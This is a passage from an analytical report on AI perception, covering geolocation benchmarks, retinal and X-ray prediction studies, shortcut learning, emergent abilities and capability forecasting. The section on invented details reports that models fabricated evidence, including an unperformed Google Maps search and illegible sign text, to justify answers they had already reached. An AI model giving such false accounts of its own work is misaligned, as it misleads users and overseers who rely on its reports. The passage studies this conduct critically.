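The automatic judge's score for a single explanation differed from the human graders' by about 12 points, nearly as much as the gap between the experts and GPT-4.1. But its scores were not consistently too high or too low, so the errors should mostly cancel over hundreds of explanations, and the gap is probably real.

Most of the gap comes from cues the models leave out. Gemini 3 Pro's precision was close to the experts', but its recall was far lower. Many of these cues are small. Experts noticed the yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge in Panama, and the faint dashed lines that mark road edges in Norway but not in Sweden. The models mentioned neither. Talreja and colleagues suspect that the models lose such details when they shrink or compress the picture. If so, people can still see some cues that the machines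 cannot.

The quality of a model's explanations was also only loosely related to the accuracy of its guesses. GPT-4.1 gave the best explanations but named the right country less often than any of the other large commercial models. Qwen3-VL named the right country in 64% of scenes, yet its explanations scored hardly better than those of a language model that had never seen the pictures. It must have used information from the pictures that its explanations did not convey.

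An explanation can score low and still be true, because the model may cite good cues that the expert left out. Talreja and colleagues accept that two explanations could point to the same country without sharing any cues, though they think this unlikely. Claims about things that are not in the picture are a clearer sign that an explanation is false.

### Invented details that fit the right answer

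Some of the models' errors are ordinary geography mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a roadside post with an orange reflector as the standard German design and chose Germany, but the scene was in Czechia. Other statements are true but don't help locate the scene, such as a remark by the small model Llama 3.2 that the sky is blue with white clouds. Models also wrote that they had checked Google Maps or Google Earth, although they had no tools.

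Models can give false explanations for correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the country in a scene from Ukraine. Its explanation included blurry Cyrillic letters on a bus stop that spelled the beginning of a nearby town's name, and a Google Maps search that confirmed the location. The search never happened, and Talreja and colleagues use the example to illustrate how models make things up.

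James Hays, a co-author, asks why an invented detail so often agrees with a correct guess. He believes that the models recognise a country implicitly, for many reasons at once, and then produce supporting evidence, some real and some fabricated (Georgia Tech). His argument is good because an invented detail carries no information about where the camera was, so a model that relied on such details would usually choose the wrong country. When invented details match the right answer, the model had probably reached that answer before inventing them.

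Some cases may have other explanations. A blurred sign may really look Cyrillic, which would be a useful cue, and the model may have invented only the letters. The prompt also asked for the location before the evidence, which encourages a model to justify an answer it has already given. The experts were told to base their explanations on their actual thinking, but no one can check that the explanations match how they reached their guesses.

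A second benchmark offers some support for Hays. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models choose the right country for 500 scenes from four options, most of them neighbours. More reasoning did not reliably help, and GPT-5's accuracy fell by up to 2.5% when it reasoned at length. We would expect this if a model recognises most countries at once and reasons afterwards. However, Qian and colleagues suggest that the pictures contained too few clues for longer reasoning to help, which would also explain the result.

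The researchers also scored the models' reasoning on 310 street-level scenes, using 861 clues that volunteers had verified by eye. They weighted each clue by how much it helped narrow down the location. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated these weights and was also one of the models tested, so the scores may favour models that reason as it does.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Ophthalmologists have looked at retinas since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, showed that a neural network could. They trained it at Google on almost 1.8 million photographs. When tested on new people, it reached an AUC of 0.97 both for mostly white British volunteers and for mostly Hispanic patients of American eye clinics. It also estimated age to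 within 3.3 years on average, but predicted body-mass index only slightly better than guessing the average.

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of the eye mattered, and showed three ophthalmologists 100 maps for each trait. For sex, 78 of the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and 71 highlighted the blood vessels. A heat map shows where the useful information is, but not what it is. These maps came from smaller, weaker networks than the one that scored 0.97, so they may not show everything the stronger network used.

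Later teams confirmed the signal, though their results varied. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports a model with an AUC of 0.93 on British volunteers. On photographs from a London eye hospital, the model was right 85% of the time when the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, was healthy and 69% when it was diseased. It was also right for 77% of pictures that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of only 0.80 in a mixed group of clinic patients.

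Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, then tested whether people could learn the cues a network had found. They trained a network on only a few thousand photographs of retinas and used it to alter pictures so that it classified them as more male or more female. In the altered pictures, the team found 14 possible differences between the sexes. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, then tested the nine that showed up there in another 400. Five appeared again: men's retinas had longer blood vessels, more branches, more branching points, denser vessels in one quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

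Delavari and colleagues next showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of retinal photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and asked which was the man's. The doctors got 52% right, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice they got 66% right, and so did 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. The researchers compare this with an older study of sexing day-old chicks, in which novices matched professionals after being told what to look for.

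The table puts people and machines on the same scale because the AUC equals the share of such pairs that a judge gets right. The photographs differed, so the comparison is rough. The result for hand-measured features comes from *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, which describes earlier work on young adults.

| Judge | Training photographs | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
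| Ophthalmologists before training | – | 52% |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 50 practice pairs | 66% |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 3,306 | 73% |
| Formula using hand-measured features | 111 | 78% |
| Korot and colleagues' network | 173,819 | 93% |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 1,779,020 | 97% |

The five differences are weak cues, each with a d′ of 0.2 to 0.3. If they were independent, their combined d′ would be about 0.55, enough to get 65% of pairs right, which is almost exactly what people achieved. But four of the five describe the same network of vessels, so their combined d′ must be lower. The participants therefore probably learned to use something besides these five differences during practice.

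Their 66% is equivalent to a d′ of about 0.6, and the Google network's 97% to about 2.7. The squares of d′ add across independent cues, so matching the network would take about 20 independent sets of cues, each as good as the one people learned. Ipek Oruç, who led the training study, expects researchers to find more differences (Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*, 2024). Korot and colleagues are more doubtful that people could ever match a network that combines tiny variations across so many pixels. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind such predictions as elusive.

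People could therefore see at least some of the cues, but had not known to look for them. This complicates the forecast, because experts can learn from a machine what to look for, which raises the limit on what they can see. A lead that seems to come from superhuman perception may come partly from knowledge that people could pick up in 15 minutes.

### Race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). Radiologists widely believe that people cannot tell this from an X-ray, though their belief is weaker evidence than the ophthalmologists' measured failure. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.98, even on chest X-rays from collections not used in training.

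The team then tried to explain the result by testing how well other information predicted race and by removing information from the images.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays of patients with no findings | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays with bone density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |

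In most cases, the networks needed only one ninth of the image for almost full accuracy. They also did well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature responsible. Many weak cues spread over the whole image, none of them essential, would explain these results. In that case, there may be no feature like the vessels in the retina to point out to a radiologist.

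The evidence was less clear when the team trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, and the AUC fell to 0.75. Disease may therefore explain part of the result, but the AUC may also have fallen because balancing the data left less of it to learn from.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reached a different conclusion for ultrasound videos of the heart. Its networks predicted age and sex accurately, even at another institution. They predicted race less accurately, and that accuracy did not carry over to the other institution. The researchers concluded that the networks had predicted race from other characteristics that differed between the groups. The two studies used different kinds of images, so both may be right. But the ultrasound study shows why a high AUC at one hospital does not prove that a network has found a new cue in the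 body.

### Recognising the hospital or the car

Shortcut learning means that a model learns a cue that predicts the answer in its training data but stops working elsewhere. For example, a model might learn to detect pneumonia from X-rays taken at two hospitals of equal size, one where 40% of patients have pneumonia and one where 4% do. If each hospital printed a different mark in the corner of its images, a model that read only the mark would reach an AUC of 0.76. Within either hospital its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing, and the mark wouldn't help it at a third hospital.

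This example also shows that testing a model within a single hospital or at a new one can reveal a shortcut. Gichoya and colleagues did both. Their networks could still predict race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine, and when the team covered any one part of the image, including the corners where such marks appear. These checks rule out the simplest shortcuts, but not a difference between patients that occurs at every hospital.

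In photo geolocation, the equivalent of the hospital's mark is the car that takes Google's Street View pictures. If a certain car or camera appears only in some countries, a model can learn to use it as a cue instead of the landscape. Human players do this too. The explanations that Talreja and colleagues collected refer to the car, the camera or Google's coverage 308 times, and to visible language 218 times. In a scene from Bangladesh, green, flooded fields suggested to one expert that the car had passed during the summer monsoon, and the expert knew of two divisions of the country that Google had recorded at that time of year.

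Whether using such a cue is cheating depends on what the result is supposed to show. Using the car is fair in a GeoGuessr match, because it is part of the picture and both sides can learn to recognise it. But a score that depends on the car is misleading as evidence that a system can locate photographs in general. Similarly, a doctor at the first hospital is right to suspect pneumonia more readily, but a model that relies on the hospital's mark will not work if a company sells it to other hospitals.

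Anthropic's and Bellingcat's tests on ordinary photographs are better evidence of general skill than any Street View match, because the models cannot have relied on cues from Google's car. They may still have used other shortcuts, such as the places that photographers tend to choose.

### Why a stated explanation is weak evidence

A model's explanation may leave out something it inferred. A system that looks for disease in X-rays could use the patient's race without reporting it, and Gichoya and colleagues warn that regulators have no strong process for detecting this. An explanation may also cite cues that had no effect on the answer or that do not exist. A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence of what it inferred and which cues it used.

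Changing the input and watching whether the answer changes is more reliable than a model's own account of its method. When Sam Patterson planted false coordinates for Bangkok in his image files, o3 still chose the Andes, which is evidence that it did not rely on those coordinates. But removing a cue can mislead when other cues can replace it. If almost any ninth of an X-ray is enough to predict race, covering one ninth will change little, even if the network was using it. Likewise, a model may choose the same country after an experimenter paints out the bollards in a street scene, because the road markings point there too. To show that a model does not use a cue, an experimenter has to remove the cues that could replace it as well, or make the cue point to a different answer from the rest.

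## Is the passing abrupt or gradual?

Progress appears gradual in most of the measured cases. Face recognition programs went from the accuracy of students to that of forensic examiners in about two years. Photo geolocation systems took seven years to go from beating well-travelled amateurs to beating top players, and chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner to world champion. But the same progress can look sudden to someone who sees only match results or new releases.

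### A narrow human range or a wide one

The best-known argument for a sudden passing is in the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. Yudkowsky replaced the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein, with a drawing of a much longer one. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end, with the last two close together, and the line continues far to the right. He reasoned that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and differ at most by small genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more in design. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

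The essay compares brain designs and gives no dates. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, spells out the forecast people often draw from it. They reason that if all humans have nearly the same design, the range of human ability must be narrow, and a steadily improving AI system will cross it before anyone notices the system is close.

Grace rejects this forecast because the smartest people may be better copies of the same design as everyone else. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one takes an afternoon, but an inventor whose first car has just reached that crawling speed still has almost all the design work to do. Differences between people may likewise come largely from harmful mutations that break parts of a good design. Human ability would then vary widely regardless of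 how hard it was to build a more intelligent machine. Her argument removes a reason to expect a fast crossing without showing that the crossing will be slow.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* uses performance results to show that the best people are many times better than mediocre ones on many tasks. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. In chess, Go and draughts, machines took decades to get from low to top human performance. AI Impacts acknowledges that its best-documented cases are board games, which may be unusual. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how wide the human range is, though he pointed out that AI crossed it in less than 7% of the field's 75-year history.

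### How long machines took

For each task, the table gives the time from the first attempt to beginner level and the time from there to the top human level. The dates come from AI Impacts, except those for limit poker (poker with fixed bet sizes), which come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that used the same template but started the human range at "better than average".

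| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top level | Dates of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years | 1957–2006 |
| Draughts | About 4 years | About 38 years | 1956–1994 |
| Go | 0–19 years | Over 30 years | Before 1987–2017 |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 20 years | 1998–2018 |
| Limit poker | Over 14 years | 18 years | 1997–2015 |
| ImageNet pictures | Over 14 years | 3 years | 2012–2015 |

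ImageNet is the only one of these tasks that involves reading pictures, and the one that best fits Yudkowsky's drawing. The player sees a photograph and may guess five categories, one of which must be right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the untrained level by having five people try the task. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The trained level is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred pictures. A neural network called AlexNet beat the untrained median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another network beat the annotator in 2015 with 4.5%. Progress continued more slowly over the next five years.

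Machines crossed this range in three years, close to their average pace. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 4.5% in 2015, an average of about 31% a year. At that pace, getting from the untrained human error rate of 19% to the trained rate of 5.1% would take about three and a half years. Progress was uneven, though. The winning error rate fell only from 28% to 26% in 2011, and then AlexNet cut it by about two fifths the next year.

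The result also depends on where researchers put the milestones. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as the average human level. It sets the beginner level at twice that error rate and the superhuman level at half of it, so AI goes from beginner to superhuman between 2013 and 2017. It starts with the first ImageNet contest in 2010, which gives three years below beginner level. AI Impacts gives over 14 because it starts with an image-reading network from 1998.

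AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses a firmer standard, dating the crossing to 2006, when a program's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, reached 2,902 and passed the highest human rating. It does not use 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because winning one match did not show that the computer was the stronger player overall. The starting point is less well supported, since the rating of 800 for a program in 1957 comes from an unsourced graph.

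If that rating is about right, programs gained an average of 43 Elo points a year while crossing the human range. From 2006 to 2020 the best rating rose by 47 points a year, to 3,558, so the pace hardly changed once programs had passed the champions. A player with a 43-point lead scores about 56% against the weaker player. The passing itself was also gradual, since at this rate a program would need about nine years to go from scoring 24% against a given champion to scoring 76%.

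The dates for other games are less reliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia. It puts beginner level at about 1956, partly because demonstrating a draughts program to shareholders reportedly raised IBM's share price. It sets the end date at 1994, although the program Chinook never beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in a completed match. They drew six games that year before Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer.

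*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its beginner date for the video game on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Its end date is AlphaStar's 5–0 win over a professional ranked about 13th that season, which shows that AlphaStar played at a high professional level but not that it was better than the best players. In poker, the 18-year crossing ends with a program that nobody could beat. Ending it in 2007, when an earlier program beat a team of six professionals, would cut it to ten years. Errors of this size matter for poker, but they would not make the chess or draughts crossing sudden.

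In Go, whether the passing looks abrupt depends on the starting point. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives over 30 years from beginner to superhuman. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs went from never having won a professional game to beating one of the world's best players 4–1 in six months. Both figures are right, because Go programs improved slowly from the 1980s and then made a large jump at the end, and the second figure covers only the jump.

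ImageNet probably differs from the games because of how people acquire the skill. A chess beginner knows almost nothing, so the human range starts near the bottom of the scale, and the first working programs were already in it. Someone with no training on ImageNet has still been recognising objects since childhood, so the range starts high and machines need years to reach it. Geolocation, or placing photographs on a map, is closer to chess because most people have never practised it, so we should expect a wide human range.

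### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a photograph contains 100 independent cues about which of two countries it shows, and a machine slowly gets better at reading all of them. The combined d′ is 10 times (the square root of 100) the d′ of each cue. The table shows the machine's accuracy on single photographs and its chance of getting ten in a row right.

| d′ of each cue | Combined d′ | One photograph right | Ten in a row right |
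|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 69% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 84% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 93% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 98% | 79% |

The machine improves by the same amount in every row. Its accuracy on single photographs rises quickly at first and then levels off. Its chance of a perfect run of ten barely moves at first, then rises by about 30 percentage points in each of the last two steps. Someone who tested it only on runs of ten would see almost no improvement until the cues reached a d′ of 0.1, and then what looked like a breakthrough.

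A contest against a person has a similar effect, because it turns a small difference in skill into a win or a loss. Suppose a human expert is right 84% of the time and a machine improves from 80% to 88%. Over 100 questions, the machine's chance of outscoring the expert rises from about 20% to 76%. Over 1,000 questions, it rises from about 1% to over 99%. A longer test shows more reliably which of them is better, but it also makes the machine's change from losing to winning look more abrupt.

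When Haas and colleagues added the comparison with known places to PIGEON, for example, the share of guesses within 1 km nearly quadrupled. But the average GeoGuessr score rose only from 4,522 to 4,531 points, and the mean error got slightly worse. An investigator looking for an exact street would have seen a large improvement that a GeoGuessr player would barely have noticed.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

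Researchers have had a similar argument about language models since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² training operations.

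Another example is a test of word meaning on which even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training method was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without a major design change, simply by being larger. But the two PaLM models that Wei and colleagues compare differ tenfold in training computation, and with no model in between, we can't tell whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew gradually.

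Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates the jumps. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them, "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the idea in a formula. Let Z be a model's underlying score and τ the pass mark. A pass-or-fail test reports only

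A = P(Z > τ)

which is the chance that the score exceeds the pass mark. Z can rise slowly and evenly with the size of the model while A goes from almost 0 to almost 1 over a short stretch.

A language model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens. Its loss on a token, L, is lower when it gives the correct token a higher probability, and that probability is e^(−L). If an answer has five tokens with equal loss, the model gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−5L). In an invented example, as the loss falls in equal steps from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 1% to 3%, 8%, 22% and 61%. A test that gives no credit for four correct tokens out of five hides most of the early progress.

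Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks with apparent jumps, the loss improved even in small models whose scores were near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only chooses an answer and so cannot lose credit for getting one part wrong.

The best evidence on their side comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models of different sizes on the same text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved steadily from the start as the training loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, a continuous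 measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, also stayed at chance level until that point.

The question format does not explain this delay, because performance improved from the beginning on a set of reading questions that were also multiple choice and also had worked examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues suggest that the exam questions were harder. Performance on them was flat up to the threshold, then climbed gradually rather than jumping straight from beginner to expert. This pattern makes it hard to predict when progress will start, but once it has started there may still be time to watch it.

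The Brier score, another continuous measure in the study, complicates the result because it did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score does not always mean a model is better at the task. For example, a model can improve its score by spreading its probability more evenly over the options when it does not know the answer.

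Two later studies found abrupt changes in small models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that learned addition from different random starting points and reports that their results fell into two separate groups, even on a continuous measure based on the worst error in each answer. Two training runs with the same design can end up with very different abilities by chance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) followed several continuous measures during training, including word length and vocabulary, and found that they shifted abruptly at the same time. If the metric alone were responsible, we would not expect different measures to shift together. Neither result shows that large models behave the same way.

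The dispute is partly about what a metric is for. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that the answer depends on how well a metric reflects mastery of the task, as well as on its mathematical form. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so the benefit to someone who needs correct sums really is sudden. Someone who wants advance warning should watch the loss or another measure that gives partial credit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested. The evidence so far suggests that many reported jumps come from the metric, but that some abilities have a real threshold.

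Thresholds should matter less for tasks that depend on many weak cues. Suppose a model learns 100 independent cues one at a time, and its d′ on each jumps from 0 to 0.3. It reaches 77% accuracy after 25 cues, 84% after about 44 and 93% after all 100. After the tenth cue, each new one adds less than a percentage point, so overall accuracy rises smoothly.

The exception is a change that makes many cues readable at once. For example, PIGEON's median error fell by more than half in a single step when it received four views of each place instead of one. Sharper vision or broader world knowledge might have the same effect in a general-purpose model. Anthropic attributes the lead of its Mythos models to these two improvements.

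### Geolocation on a logarithmic scale

Geolocation errors range from metres to thousands of kilometres, so ratios describe progress better than differences. Halving the error from 2,000 km to 1,000 km counts the same as halving it from 100 km to 50 km. The table compares median errors from earlier sections and gives each gap as a number of halvings.

| Comparison | Median errors (km) | Ratio | Halvings |
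|---|---|---|---|
| Master and Champion players | 174 and 151 | 1.15 | 0.2 |
| Gold and Champion players | 1,714 and 151 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Mythos Preview | 181 and 37 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| PlaNet (2016) and PIGEOTTO (2023) | Over 2,500 and 333 | Over 7.5 | Over 2.9 |

On this scale, each of the two expectations about the human range is right about part of it. The range is wide from Gold to Champion but very narrow from Master to Champion. The gap between Master and Champion may be somewhat larger than it looks, because GeoGuessr makes the rounds harder as a match goes on, so Champions faced harder scenes on average if their matches lasted longer.

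The last row gives a rough idea of the pace. PlaNet and PIGEOTTO, the version of PIGEON for ordinary photographs, estimated the locations of the same set of Flickr pictures in tests seven years apart. The median error halved every 2.4 years or faster. At exactly 2.4 years per halving, machines would need about eight years to go from a Gold player's error to a Champion's, but only about six months to go from a Master's to a Champion's. The same steady improvement would therefore look gradual to a researcher who started measuring at Gold level and abrupt to one who started at Master level.

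The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos Preview is about eleven times as large as the gap between Masters and Champions. At the pace of the last row, it would represent more than five years of progress. But the two models belong to different classes that Anthropic tested in the same study, so the gap shows how far apart its models are at one time rather than how fast they improve. To measure the rate of progress, someone would have to test successive models of one class on the same photographs and compare their release dates.

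### Who sees a jump

For the field as a whole, machines passed people at geolocation gradually. They beat amateurs in 2016 and top players in 2023, and published error rates fell between those years. Progress was uneven, however. In 2023 the earlier record holder, GeoDecoder, had a median error of about 750 km on the Flickr set in the table, and PIGEOTTO cut it to 333 km the same year. That drop of more than half is much larger than the gap between Masters and Champions. Anyone following the research could have seen machines approaching the top players for years, but might have missed when they passed them.

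A single line of models can improve much less evenly, because it depends on one developer's choices. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored 4,306 and 4,352 points, almost the same, on rounds from the GeoGuessr world championship. Gemini 3 Pro was no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at naming the country in a street scene, but it scored almost twice as high on difficult medical scans. A developer who tests a new model on only a few cue-integration tasks could easily miss a large change in the others.

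The passing is most likely to seem sudden to a user who sees only new releases. Suppose a developer releases one model a year and its models improve at the steady pace above. Each release then cuts the median error by about 25%, while a Champion's error is only 13% smaller than a Master's. One release could be slightly worse than a Master and the next better than a Champion, even if progress hasn't sped up.

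Switching to a different class of model can produce an even larger jump. A user who moved from Claude Sonnet 5 to Mythos Preview would see the median error fall from 384 to 37 km without any advance in the field. A new release can also perform worse than earlier ones, as GPT-5 did in the Bellingcat test that GIJN describes.

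## How well can the date of passing be forecast?

Forecasts of when AI will match the best people have been most accurate when based on scores from several generations of models and a human score for comparison. In October 2025, for example, researchers projected that language models would match top human forecasters in November 2026, and several models had probably done so by July. Forecasts based on scores near zero, or on experts' impressions alone, have been much less accurate.

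### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to plot the best score for each year and extend the line. Because a percentage cannot pass 100, forecasters usually fit an S-curve, which is a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of correct answers. The choice of curve matters most near the top. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best score rose from about 44% in 2020 to 86% in 2024, and human experts score about 90%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A straight line in percentages covers the last four points in less than five months, while a straight line in log-odds needs nine.

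An error in the forecast score also causes an error in the forecast date. If scores rise by 10 points a year and the forecast is 6 points off, the date is off by about seven months. If they rise by 3 points a year, the same 6-point error makes the date wrong by two years.

Trends in benchmark scores can change for reasons that have little to do with ability. Test questions leak into training data, and developers who aim for a high score may raise it without improving the skill being tested. A benchmark also becomes uninformative once the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets around this last problem by placing models on one scale that spans many benchmarks, easy and hard. A forecast made with this method in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed.

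Changing the test creates another break. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of this measure. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were about 1.2 times as large on the new version, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of 2.3 on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without correcting for this would mistake the change of test for faster progress.

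### A back-test on photographs

A back-test makes a forecast from old data only and compares it with what then happened. The photo set YFCC26k allows one for geolocation. In the results that Haas and colleagues collected, the share of photographs placed within 1 km rose from 4.4% in 2016 to 10.5% in 2023. The calculation for 2026 has four steps:

1. The log-odds in 2016 were ln(0.044 / 0.956) = −3.079.
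2. The log-odds in 2023 were ln(0.105 / 0.895) = −2.143.
3. The rise per year was (3.079 − 2.143) / 7 = 0.1337.
4. Three more years give −2.143 + 3 × 0.1337 = −1.742, which converts back to 1 / (1 + e^1.742) = 14.9%.

In 2026, Anthropic's best model placed 23.7% of its test photographs within 1 km. The forecast was almost nine percentage points too low, and the line would not have reached 23.7% until 2030.

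The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of photographs differ. Both come from the same large Flickr collection, but Anthropic filtered and balanced its selection and used only photographs with precise location tags. The filtering alone could raise the score considerably. Suppose the forecast of 14.9% was exactly right for unfiltered photographs, and 37% of these were impossible to place. If Anthropic had removed all of that 37%, the same model would score 23.7% on the rest. Anthropic does not say what share it removed. Precise tags would also raise the score, because a correct guess counts as a miss when the tag is a few kilometres off.

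The line also runs through the scores of purpose-built systems, while the 2026 result comes from a general-purpose model with far broader training. The earlier scores could not have shown when general-purpose models would overtake specialised ones. The forecast looks better against other general-purpose models, since Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of Anthropic's photographs within 1 km and Claude Opus 5 placed 18.0%.

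A stricter test uses only YFCC26k, fitting the line to scores from 2016 and 2018 to forecast those for 2023. The line gives 8.4% at 1 km, where the actual score was 10.5%, and 41% at 750 km, where it was 63.2%. This forecast was also too low, even though the photographs and the kind of system had not changed. Most of the error at 750 km comes from one system, PIGEOTTO. GeoDecoder, also from 2023, reached 49.6%, so before PIGEOTTO appeared the forecast would have seemed only 8 or 9 points too low.

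### Predicting from training compute

Calendar time does not itself improve a model, so some forecasters start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They rely on scaling laws, formulas for how a language model's training loss falls as the model and its training data grow. A common form is

L = a / N^α + b / D^β + e

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and e is the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers fit the other constants to models they have already trained. The forecaster then fits an S-curve that relates the loss to the score on a benchmark and reads off the score for a larger model.

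Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) back-tested this method on models of 36 sizes by hiding the results of the larger ones. When the hidden models had up to ten times as much compute as the rest, predictions of the average score across many tasks were off by 6 percentage points on average. Errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The method predicted scores on over half of the individual tasks with an error below 10%, but a few predictions were badly wrong, particularly for multiple-choice tasks.

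A forecast in units of compute has to be converted into a date. Epoch AI expected models to pass the human level of 80% on BIG-Bench, a set of language tasks, at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and gave a 90% chance that they would do so by 5 × 10²⁶, about eight times as much. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles roughly every nine months. At that pace, an eightfold increase would take a little over two years.

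The method has become harder to use because companies no longer publish how much compute they use for training. Costa found no figure for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses while answering, which can raise its score considerably.

### Why single tasks are harder to predict than the loss

The training loss is smooth because it averages over billions of words. A score on one task depends on a few hundred questions and on how the test converts probabilities into marks. Pass-or-fail scoring can create apparent jumps, as the previous section showed, and multiple-choice tests have a further problem.

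Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 30%. One spreads the other 70% evenly over three wrong options, about 23% each, so it picks the right answer. The other gives 40% to a single wrong option and picks that. A measure based only on the correct option's probability scores both models the same, even though only the first answers correctly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as one reason downstream accuracy is hard to predict. To forecast accuracy, one must also forecast how probability moves among the wrong answers, which the scaling laws for loss don't cover.

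*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment sometimes altered the trend completely. Some of the other 61% may still be forecastable with a different curve, but the forecaster would have to know in advance which curve to use.

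Loss is still informative when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models with equal loss on the same text have the same abilities, even if their size and design differ. But often no one can say beforehand what those abilities will be. Developers also change their training data between generations, which limits how far outsiders can use this result.

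### Predicting one ability from others

Models that score well on one public test tend to score well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this pattern to forecast new scores without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted sums of these scores that best captured the differences between models. One sum, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%.

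The forecast for a new task is an S-curve in these sums:

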